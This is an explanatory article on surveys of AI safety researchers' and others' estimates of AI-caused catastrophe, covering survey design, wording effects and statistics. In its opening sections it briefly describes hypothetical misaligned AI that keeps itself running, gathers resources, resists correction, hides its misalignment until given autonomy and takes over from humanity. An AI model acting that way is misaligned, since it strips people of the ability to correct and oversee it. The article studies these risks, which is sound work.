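# Surveys of AI safety researchers on the probability of catastrophe and the most promising research

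## What do these surveys ask, and whom do they ask?

AI safety research mainly aims to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence rather than to make AI systems more capable. Since 2008, and mostly since 2020, people in this field have answered surveys about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, what form the catastrophe would take and which work deserves more effort. The main surveys of safety specialists have between 44 and about 125 respondents, so a few people's answers can change a result.

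Much of the field is technical. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that developers and users intend, and they call a system's failure to do so misalignment. Some study the inner workings of trained models (interpretability). Others write evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as deceive the people supervising it. Governance researchers work on laws, company rules and international agreements.

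The main worry is that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their goals line by line, and have no dependable way to check which goals the systems have ended up with. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gave its respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the problem: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that plans better than people do would have reason, under almost any goal, to keep itself running and gather resources, and people might then be unable to correct it. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers inside the AI companies worry about how this combines with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their own successors. A system's misalignment may stay hidden until it has more autonomy, and by then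 it could be building the next system. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" of capabilities outrunning people's ability to understand or control the systems. Some researchers worry more about what people will do with AI, such as fighting a war that it made possible or setting up a dictatorship that nobody can remove.

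### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the death of every human being. Disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses control over its future. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, meaning roughly the good futures still open to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the irreversible collapse of civilisation as a separate endpoint and excludes disasters humanity could recover from.

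Suppose that by 2080 AI systems run every government and large company. People live comfortably but can never again change a decision that matters. This is disempowerment, not extinction. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on how good a future the systems create compared with the one people could have had. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues from the premise that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. He grants that someone optimistic about what the systems would create should count the loss as much smaller. Two respondents could therefore expect the same future and give opposite answers to a question about existential catastrophe.

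If terrorists used AI to design a plague that killed three billion people, and civilisation recovered within a century, none of the three terms would apply. Yet the plague would far exceed the threshold in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts estimated the chance of "catastrophic" outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The threshold for "severe harm" in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is lower still, at 100 deaths or $10 billion. We can therefore infer little about the chance of extinction from a high probability of catastrophe in either sense.

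Researchers' public warnings differ in the same way. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) records that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. That month the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. People could survive a loss of control, and Christiano's phrase does not include a numerical probability.

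### Probabilities, scenario weights and priorities

Many of the surveys ask respondents for the total probability of catastrophe, which people in the field call a person's p(doom). The number is precise only if the question specifies the event, its cause and a deadline, and the surveys have specified these differently. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled that attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from "superintelligent AI". In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, without naming AI as the cause.

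Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been. He set no deadline and avoided the word "catastrophe". He asked two versions of the question, one in which the cause was too little technical safety research and one in which it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

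A different kind of question takes the catastrophe as given and asks how it happened. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, told respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to divide the probability among five described scenarios and an "other" option. The scenarios ranged from a takeover by a single hostile AI system to a war between humans. Such an answer is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. To find how likely a respondent thinks an AI-driven existential war is, one has to multiply:

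P(war catastrophe) = P(any AI catastrophe) × P(war, given an AI catastrophe)

Two people can give a scenario the same weight and still differ fortyfold in how likely they think it is. If both give war a weight of 20%, but one puts the total chance of catastrophe at 40% and the other at 1%, the first sees an 8% chance of a war catastrophe and the second a 0.2% chance. Clarke and colleagues also asked for the total, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

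In a forum exchange, *Is one question combining the risk of "too much" AI use*, one of the survey's authors said that a catastrophe counts as an AI catastrophe if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a disaster that more AI would have prevented. The author added that the survey was not meant to find out which interventions respondents favoured.

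Two surveys asked about the research itself. O'Brien and colleagues listed 105 areas of technical research and asked respondents how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, with two statements about each. The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (importance), and the second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress (tractability). In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) had alignment researchers rate how promising various research directions were. The three work at AE Studio, which does its own alignment research.

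The summit's organisers asked whether each area should get more or fewer resources, given what the field already spends. A respondent who wants fewer resources for an area may still think it important, just as a city council may consider clean water its most vital service but want the next million to go to buses because the waterworks has what it needs.

### Safety researchers, machine-learning authors and forecasters

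Nobody has a membership list of AI safety researchers, so each survey team made its own. Clarke and colleagues wrote to 135 people at leading safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established alignment group. He sent his questions to its research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and relied on contacts at five other organisations to pass them on. AE Studio posted an open call on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field talks, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. O'Brien and colleagues chose key papers in each of their areas and invited the first authors, then added people whom specialists had recommended. The lists overlap, but a person could easily be on one and not another. Most of these people chose their career at least partly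 because they already thought the risk was serious.

Machine-learning researchers in general are a much larger group, and few of them work on safety. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it contacted every author it could reach from six publication venues. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, caution that these people are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill in forecasting.

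The two groups also differ in temperament. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an account by an academic AI researcher who attended a safety organisation's event in October 2026, traces academics' dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", periods when overpromising had given the field a bad name. According to the account, academics are still a bit more cautious, although AI now has so many capabilities that worrying about it no longer takes much speculation.

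Other surveys have asked AI researchers and experts different questions. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, as described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The replies show what concerns the researchers, but not how likely they think any outcome is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey about slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

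Some surveys also include trained forecasters, the best known of whom are the superforecasters, a pool kept by the company Good Judgment Inc. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), one way to join is to forecast geopolitical questions very accurately in the company's online tournament. Most superforecasters are not AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues brought 88 of them together with specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk, and asked how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. Estimates rely heavily on opinion because no such event has ever happened and there is no past frequency to use.

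### Medians, means and missing answers

Answers to these questions tend to be skewed, with many low numbers and a few very high ones. Imagine nine people who give the following probabilities of catastrophe, in per cent:

1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 25, 60, 95

The median is the middle answer, 10%. The mean is the sum divided by nine, which is 24%, and six of the nine people gave a lower number than that. If the most worried person says 50% instead of 95%, the mean drops to 19% and the median stays at 10%. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, because the mean depends on how extreme the high answers are. Comparing one survey's mean with another's median is an error, and a large one with data like these.

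The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers. Here it runs from the third answer (3%) to the seventh (25%). Some papers give both ends of the range, and others give only the distance between them, here 22 percentage points. A wide range means that the respondents disagree with one another, even if each is quite sure of their own answer.

All of this describes the people who replied. The response rate, or the share of invited people who replied, was 56% for Clarke and colleagues, about 38% for Bensinger and about 10% for O'Brien and colleagues. An open call like AE Studio's has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't respond.

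A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. This is called non-response bias. Suppose a survey goes to 100 people, of whom 40 would put the probability of catastrophe at 30% and 60 would put it at 2%. If everyone replied, the median would be 2%. If only 30 of the first group and 15 of the second replied, the median would be 30%, even with a respectable response rate of 45%.

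Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined AI Impacts' 2023 invitation after reading the questions because he thought they promoted the idea of an existential threat, Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Bensinger warned that people's views may also have made them more or less likely to respond to his own survey. Even if everyone responded, a survey would still be biased if its invitation list favored one side.

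### The main surveys

| Year | Who ran it | Who was asked | How many answered | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Clarke and colleagues | AI safety and governance researchers | 75 of 135 | Total probability; weights on five scenarios and "other" |
| 2021 | Bensinger | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 of about 117 | Two total probabilities, each tied to a cause |
| 2022 | Karger and colleagues | Superforecasters; specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk; general existential-risk experts | 88; 59; 15 | Probability of extinction from AI by 2100 |
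| 2022 | Grace and colleagues (AI Impacts) | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 738 | Total probability; priority of safety research |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues (AI Impacts) | Authors at six AI publication venues | 2,778 of about 20,000 | Total probability in several wordings; priority of safety research |
| 2024 | Berg and colleagues (AE Studio) | Alignment researchers, by open call | About 125 | Promise of research directions; views on the state of the field |
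| 2024–25 | O'Brien and colleagues | Specialists in technical safety and security research | 53 of 515 | Importance and tractability of 105 research areas |
| 2025 (published) | Field | AI experts | 111 | Views on existential risk and the reasons for them |
| 2025 (published) | University College London team | AI researchers in more than 90 countries | Over 4,000 | Open question about worries |
| 2025 | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | International AI experts, in three rounds | 272 | Probability and severity of 24 risks |
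| 2026 | Organisers of the Summit on Existential Security | Summit attendees | 59 published | Total probability by 2100; marginal questions on resources |

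## How likely do safety researchers say an AI catastrophe is?

In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 14% to 50%.

No answer in the published set was below 5%, and the highest was 95%. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common. A second cluster ran from 50% upwards, and nine people (15%) answered 70% or more. Without those nine, the mean would fall below 28%.

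The organisers published answers only from people who agreed to publication, and warned that the group probably over-represents people who already think these risks deserve dedicated work. Some forum readers also objected that the organisers had favoured one school of thought when choosing whom to invite.

### What the summit's attendees counted as disempowerment

The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover all causes. For the same two outcomes, a respondent's figure for AI alone could therefore be lower than the published one but not higher. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and expected most of the danger to come from indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

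Respondents also read "disempowerment" in different ways. One would not count a future without today's humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another used the word only for futures in which few or no human values survive, which excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares many of our values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought this might not make the future bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their time even now.

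These readings can change an answer a lot. Suppose someone gives extinction a 5% chance, a hostile AI takeover that leaves people alive 10%, and a voluntary handover to benevolent AI systems 20%. This person should answer 35% if the handover counts as disempowerment and 15% if it doesn't.

In the forum discussion of the results, one researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in the next decade. Someone with these views could answer 35% or 9%, depending on whether the question was about takeover or extinction.

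The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). Timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates (the square of r). If timelines and risk estimates were unrelated, a random sample of 59 people would still show a correlation this strong about one time in twenty.

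The latest of the AGI dates was 2045, 55 years before the survey's deadline. The person who answered 5% and the person who answered 95% therefore probably disagree mostly about what happens once AGI exists, or about dangers unrelated to it, rather than about whether it will arrive this century.

### Other estimates from 2026

The summit survey appears to be the latest in which safety specialists gave a total probability. In the newer survey that Sandle reported on, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer a probability from this. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may want a slowdown because so much is at stake, and someone who puts it at 30% may oppose one because they expect a less careful developer to take the lead.

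The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk if current trends continued. The study's threshold for catastrophic harm is far below extinction.

Individual researchers and executives have also given estimates, several of them close to the summit's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 10% to 20% for extinction from AI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 25% for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure equals the summit's median, but things could go really badly without anyone going extinct. The list also includes only people who chose to state a number in public. Axios adds that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about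 a technology without precedent. If so, some of these figures mean little more than "I can't rule out a catastrophe".

Non-specialists can also give high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard. Before the event began, their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, well above the summit's mean. The paper attributes the high figure partly to who chose to come.

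### The 2021 survey and its two questions

In May 2021, 44 people answered Bensinger's survey. They estimated the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and the chance that this will happen because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended.

For the first question, he asked respondents to compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that had made a huge effort on technical safety. He suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, who work on the problem for 200 years of their own time before anyone builds AGI. Respondents were therefore estimating the probability that we lose something more research could have saved. Someone who believes that nobody can ever make powerful AI safe should give a low answer to the first question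 and a high one to the second.

The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One respondent answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

Some respondents gave very different answers to the two questions. One who gave 20% and 90% thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient, because the world would also need major efforts of many other kinds. Another, who gave 26% and 66%, listed three ways to fail even with good research: the company building the system might apply the solution badly or not at all, safer systems might always perform worse and so lose out to competitors, or the problem might have no solution. A few people gave a higher number for the first question. One of them, who gave 73% and 70%, explained that AI poses some existential dangers besides misalignment and that technical work could prevent those too.

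Many respondents called their numbers uncertain or unstable, and several said that their answer depended on how they read the question. One answered 50% to the second question, which, taken literally, also covers futures that fall short because nobody ever builds AI advanced enough to help. This respondent did not think of that as misalignment and would have answered about 15% on a narrower reading that excluded it. Another was unsure whether to count a future that is far better than the present but could have been drastically better still, and answered 20% as a compromise between counting such futures and counting only disasters.

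The answers also differed greatly between organisations. Five of the 27 people who named an employer worked, like Bensinger, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They averaged 70% on the first question and 80% on the second. The other 22 averaged 19% and 28%, and the OpenAI staff among them averaged 21% on the second question. The 17 people who named no employer, some of whom may also have worked at MIRI, averaged 45% on the second question. Leaving out the five known MIRI staff lowers the overall mean for that question from 40% to about 35%.

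In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by unsolved technical safety problems. He repeated the claim in a 2021 forum argument, which prompted him to run the survey. The result was below the 80% he had predicted. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of the five organisations, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10% on the first question, as did 10 of the 15 technical researchers (67%). He thought that opinion in the field had probably shifted since 2017, but also that his original claim now looked doubtful.

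The prediction required answers above 10%, and at least two of the technical researchers who fell short had answered exactly 10%, a natural round number for anyone who thinks the risk is serious but unlikely. If the prediction had been "10% or more", at least 13 of the 19 (68%) would have met it, including at least 12 of the 15 technical researchers (80%). It would still have failed for the whole group, but by much less.

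Another forum user, who had also done some work on AI risk, published a forecast before the results came out. It erred in the other direction, predicting a median of 6% and a mean of 14% on the first question, when the actual figures were 20% and 30%. People who follow the field closely can evidently be quite wrong about what their colleagues believe.

### The 2020 survey and the value of the field's own work

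Nine months before Bensinger's survey, Clarke and colleagues had asked a similar group for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their definition of an existential catastrophe referred to intelligent life that began on Earth, not to humanity alone, so the end of the human species would not have to count if worthy successors survived. Seventy-five people responded to the survey, and the team asked for the total probability under three conditions:

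| Condition | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within the next 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| At any time, if the longtermist and allied communities did no further work | 25% | 32% |

On average, respondents placed about half of the risk after 2070. Someone who mainly feared a catastrophe within a decade or two would have answered the first two questions almost identically.

For the third question, respondents had to imagine that people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality put no further work or money into AI safety and governance, and that nothing else important changed. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Effective altruists try to find how to do the most good with limited resources. The rationality community studies how to reason better, and its main forum is LessWrong. Many of the people who first worried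 about AI takeover came from these three overlapping groups.

Going by the means, respondents expected the future work of these communities to lower the risk from 32% to 23%, a reduction of nine percentage points, or a little over a quarter. That would be a major achievement for a small community, since many people put the total existential risk from AI at less than nine percent. The respondents seem to have thought that their field was well worth having but likely to leave most of the risk in place.

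The medians fall further, from 25% to 10%, but this doesn't mean the typical respondent credited the field with a 15-point reduction. The person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. If the same people answered both questions, the difference between the means is the average change in their answers.

The respondents, whose median estimate was 10%, were assuming that safety work would continue. A low estimate from a safety researcher may therefore express confidence in the research rather than a belief that the danger was always small, so it isn't a reason to cut that research.

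There are reasons to treat the nine points cautiously. Many respondents were judging the worth of their own careers. They know the work better than outsiders do, but most people who had concluded that it was useless would have left the field and not received the survey. The imagined world is also hard to picture. It still includes the work of safety researchers at companies, governments and universities who have no tie to these communities. The more of the necessary work a respondent expected those researchers to do, the smaller the difference they should have seen between the two worlds. Finally, the question removes all of the communities' future work at once, so a donor can't use the answers to estimate how much an extra researcher or an extra million dollars would achieve.

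### Why the figures are not a trend

The forerunner of these surveys took place in July 2008, when participants in an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median estimate of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI. The median was also 5% for extinction caused by molecular nanotechnology weapons, 4% for all wars together, 2% for the largest engineered pandemic, and 19% for extinction from any cause.

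The participants' median estimate was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing at least a billion people and for it killing everyone. For wars, the medians were 30% for killing at least a billion people and 4% for killing everyone. The participants apparently thought that an AI system able to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone, while a war that deadly would usually leave survivors.

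Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and advised treating its results with caution. They did not state how many people answered, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If so, the true medians would be lower. The participants also differed from the AI specialists in the later surveys, because the conference covered every kind of global disaster.

| Survey | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Median | Mean |
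|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom | Human extinction | Superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% | Not given |
| 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom | Human extinction | Any | 2100 | 19% | Not given |
| 2020, Clarke and colleagues | Existential catastrophe | AI, including misuse and war | None | 10% | 23% |
| 2021, Bensinger, first question | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | Too little technical safety research | None | 20% | 30% |
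| 2021, Bensinger, second question | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | AI not doing what its deployers intended | None | 30% | 40% |
| 2026, summit organisers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The figures of 5% in 2008, 10% in 2020 and 25% in 2026 are weak evidence of a steep rise, because the 2026 question did not name AI as the cause. Its nearest counterpart from 2008 is the 19% for extinction from any cause, which is only six points lower. The 2026 question also counted disempowerment, which should have pushed the answers up, so the real rise may be even smaller.

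The 2020 and 2021 surveys show even more clearly why differences between surveys may not reflect changes in opinion. They took place nine months apart, in August 2020 and May 2021, and drew partly on the same organisations. Bensinger's second question left out deliberate misuse, which Clarke and colleagues had included, so it should have produced a lower median. Instead, its median was 30%, compared with 10% for Clarke and colleagues. Differences in wording, answer options and the mix of respondents are a likelier explanation than such a large rise in pessimism in nine months. The 20-point gap is as large as the difference between the 2008 figure of 5% and the 2026 figure of 25%.

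The samples are also small. Even if the 59 summit respondents had been drawn at random from a much larger field, the margin of error on their mean would be about six percentage points in either direction. That is enough to account for the difference between their 34% and the 40% on Bensinger's second question, even if the two questions had been about the same thing, which they were not.

Researchers may well have become more worried since 2008 or 2021. To find out, someone would have to ask the same question every few years, of the same people or at least people chosen in the same way. Bensinger described his survey as a one-off, and nobody appears to have repeated any of the others with safety researchers.

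## How much do the wording and the answer options change the numbers?

The 2020 and 2021 surveys are the best ones for studying how wording affects safety researchers' answers, because the two teams discussed on a forum why their medians were so far apart. The median was 10% in the 2020 survey and 30% in the 2021 survey, even though the 2020 question was broader.

The 2020 definition covered even a nuclear war that a safe AGI would have prevented if someone had built one in time. When a reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed this out, the team replied that they had intended to include such cases and should have made this clear. Respondents who noticed this had a reason to give a higher probability, which makes the low median more puzzling.

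| | Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | Bensinger's second question, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Existential catastrophe", with a definition | The future's value is drastically less than it could have been |
| Causes | Any development, use or governance of AI that humanity could have handled differently | AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted |
| How to answer | Choose one of 33 percentages from a list | Write in a probability |
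| Who saw individual answers | The three organisers | Bensinger, who then published them without names |
| Median | 10% | 30% |

### Four explanations for the gap

One of the 2020 survey's authors thought the two descriptions of the event meant nearly the same thing, but that Bensinger's sounded more likely. A wonderful future that falls far short of an even better one easily fits Bensinger's wording, but few people would call it a catastrophe. The same author suspected that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction", because people often skip definitions. Those respondents would have left out catastrophes that humanity survives.

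Bensinger pointed to the list of answers, which had fourteen options below 10%, starting at 0.0001%, and only two above 90%. Respondents could take this as a hint that low answers were normal. The middle option was 20%, so an unsure person who leaned towards the middle would have picked 20%, whereas the middle of an open scale is 50%.

The list of answer options also began with the lowest numbers. Bensinger had to scroll down three pages on his screen to see options as high as 65% or 80%. Respondents might start from the first numbers they see and not adjust far enough upwards, an effect known as anchoring. Bensinger doubted that the order had mattered much.

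The last explanation is that some respondents may have found it awkward to send Bensinger, a colleague, a very low number under their own names. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, he warned that respondents knew he considered the risk high, and that some might have followed the forum argument that led to the survey. He removed respondents' names before publishing the answers, so at least some people had told him who they were.

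The published data cannot test any of the four explanations, because no respondent is reported to have answered the same question in two forms. They do allow a partial test of a rival explanation, that the samples contained different mixes of people. Among the 22 respondents who named an employer other than MIRI, the median on Bensinger's second question was 26%, still far above 10%. MIRI's staff therefore account for little of the gap, though the samples differed in other ways too. The individual answers from 2020 might show whether people bunched where the answer options were closest together, but the team had promised that only its three members would see them.

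A new survey could test the effect of the list by giving it to a random half of the respondents and giving the other half a blank answer box. But there are few researchers in the field to survey. With 75 respondents whose answers vary as much as these do, a difference of less than about ten points between the two halves' means would be hard to tell from chance. Testing the phrase and the list together would mean splitting the same respondents into four groups.

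### How one person's answer moves

The comments on Bensinger's survey show how much the wording of a question can change an answer. One respondent answered 50% to the second question but would have said 15% on a narrower reading. Three others described smaller shifts.

One respondent answered 56% after taking "not doing what the people deploying them wanted" to mean doing things that are bad for the future. The respondent explained that these differ because the deployers may want something bad, and an AI system that disobeyed them could then do good. On the literal reading, this person's answer was 38%. Another respondent answered 96% and expected many deployers not to care what their systems did, but still counted the resulting disaster as unintended because the deployers would not have expected to die in it. If this respondent had not counted it as unintended, the answer might have been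 85%.

The third respondent was unsure whether the ten thousand researchers imagined in the first question would build AGI themselves or only give a blueprint to whoever does. If they only provide a blueprint, the builders may ignore it, and the respondent put the chance of losing something the research could have saved at 15%. If they build AGI themselves, their research would do more good, so more would be lost without it, and the answer rises to about 30%.

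These shifts range from 11 to 35 points, and the two surveys' medians differ by 20 points, but the comments don't establish that wording explains the difference. If the three people who gave alternative answers to the second question had used them, its mean would have dropped by only about 1.5 points. The median would hardly have moved, because two of the three would still have been above 30%. Wording can change a survey's result a lot only if it shifts many respondents' answers in the same direction. Most of Bensinger's respondents offered no alternative number, and he noticed that people with high estimates commented more than the rest.

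### Random assignment among machine-learning authors

The survey of machine-learning authors is large enough to test the effect of wording with an experiment. Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of several questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the stated cause and in whether there was a deadline.

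| Cause and deadline | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

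Losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end humanity, so it cannot be more likely to do so than AI advances overall. Yet the narrower question got higher answers in both 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* called the 2022 result "weirdly more" and suggested that it might come from having asked different people. That was reasonable at the time, because with groups of about 150, chance alone would produce a difference in means as large as the observed 4.8 points about one time in twelve. The 2023 difference was smaller, at 3.2 points, but the groups were much bigger, and chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred.

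Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the general statement that includes it. The "human inability to control" wording describes a way AI could cause disaster, which respondents who saw "future AI advances" had to think of for themselves. No individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version.

The medians make the effect look larger than it is. Many people answer 5% or 10% and few choose anything in between, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. In 2023, 51.4% of the 661 people who got the question about control answered 10% or more. If ten of them had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%.

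A deadline of about 2123 lowered the machine-learning authors' mean by less than two points, which is surprisingly little. In Clarke and colleagues' 2020 survey, a 50-year limit cut safety researchers' mean roughly in half. That limit was shorter and the respondents were different, but the format may matter too. The safety researchers answered with and without the limit, so they could see what had changed, while each machine-learning author saw only one version.

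Answers barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which used the same wording. The medians were identical and the means moved by about one point or less, even though ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and the later one drew on authors from four more publication venues. This is another reason to doubt that safety researchers' opinions moved by 20 points between August 2020 and May 2021.

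Respondents were also asked to divide 100% among five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" (Grace, 2023). The median for the worst outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, the same as for the plain question about AI advances. In 2023, however, the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the plain question. Having to divide up 100% may discourage people from putting 80% or 90% on a single outcome. But the means were much closer in 2022, at 14% and 15.7%, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

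Wording had a far larger effect on forecasts of when AI would reach human level. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was by certain dates, and the other half when its probability would reach certain levels. For machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. The team doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight when combining the answers.

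The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about "tasks" and 2116 when it was about "occupations". The questions also differed in that only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Still, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job, so it is hard to believe that the 69-year gap reflects a real difference in what respondents expect.

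*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a small survey from a Harvard event in March 2026. It used Grace and colleagues' question about AI advances, but added an instruction to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded and replaced the open answer field with seven ranges. The lowest range was "under 5%", and the middle one was "40–60%", labelled "roughly a coin flip". Before the talk, the audience's median fell in the middle range, about ten times the machine-learning authors' median of 5%. An unsure person might well pick the middle range. The paper lists the instruction, the ranges, the self-selected audience and the two years between the surveys as possible causes of the difference, but it cannot separate their effects.

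### From 2% to one in 30 million

The largest known effect of wording comes from the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament for superforecasters and specialists, put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". According to a passage from the institute's report in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the examples included the following:

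- a coin landing tails (1 in 2)
- dying from a lightning strike at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million)

The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Taken literally, the typical respondent now considered AI-caused extinction by 2100 a third as likely as a given baby growing up to be president.

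The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which mattered more. People are used to seeing odds of one in several million for lotteries and percentages for elections, so the format alone may steer them towards different numbers. The examples clearly had some influence. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test without the lowest examples. Several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that AI-caused extinction was as unlikely as anything they could think of. If so, "1 in 30 million" reflects a general sense that extinction is very unlikely rather than a calculation.

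The first answers are not obviously better. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI but put the chance of human extinction at "maybe like 15%", which many people would call alarmingly high. Surveys that ask the public for percentages also don't agree well with each other. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans gave a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. The graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had said 2%.

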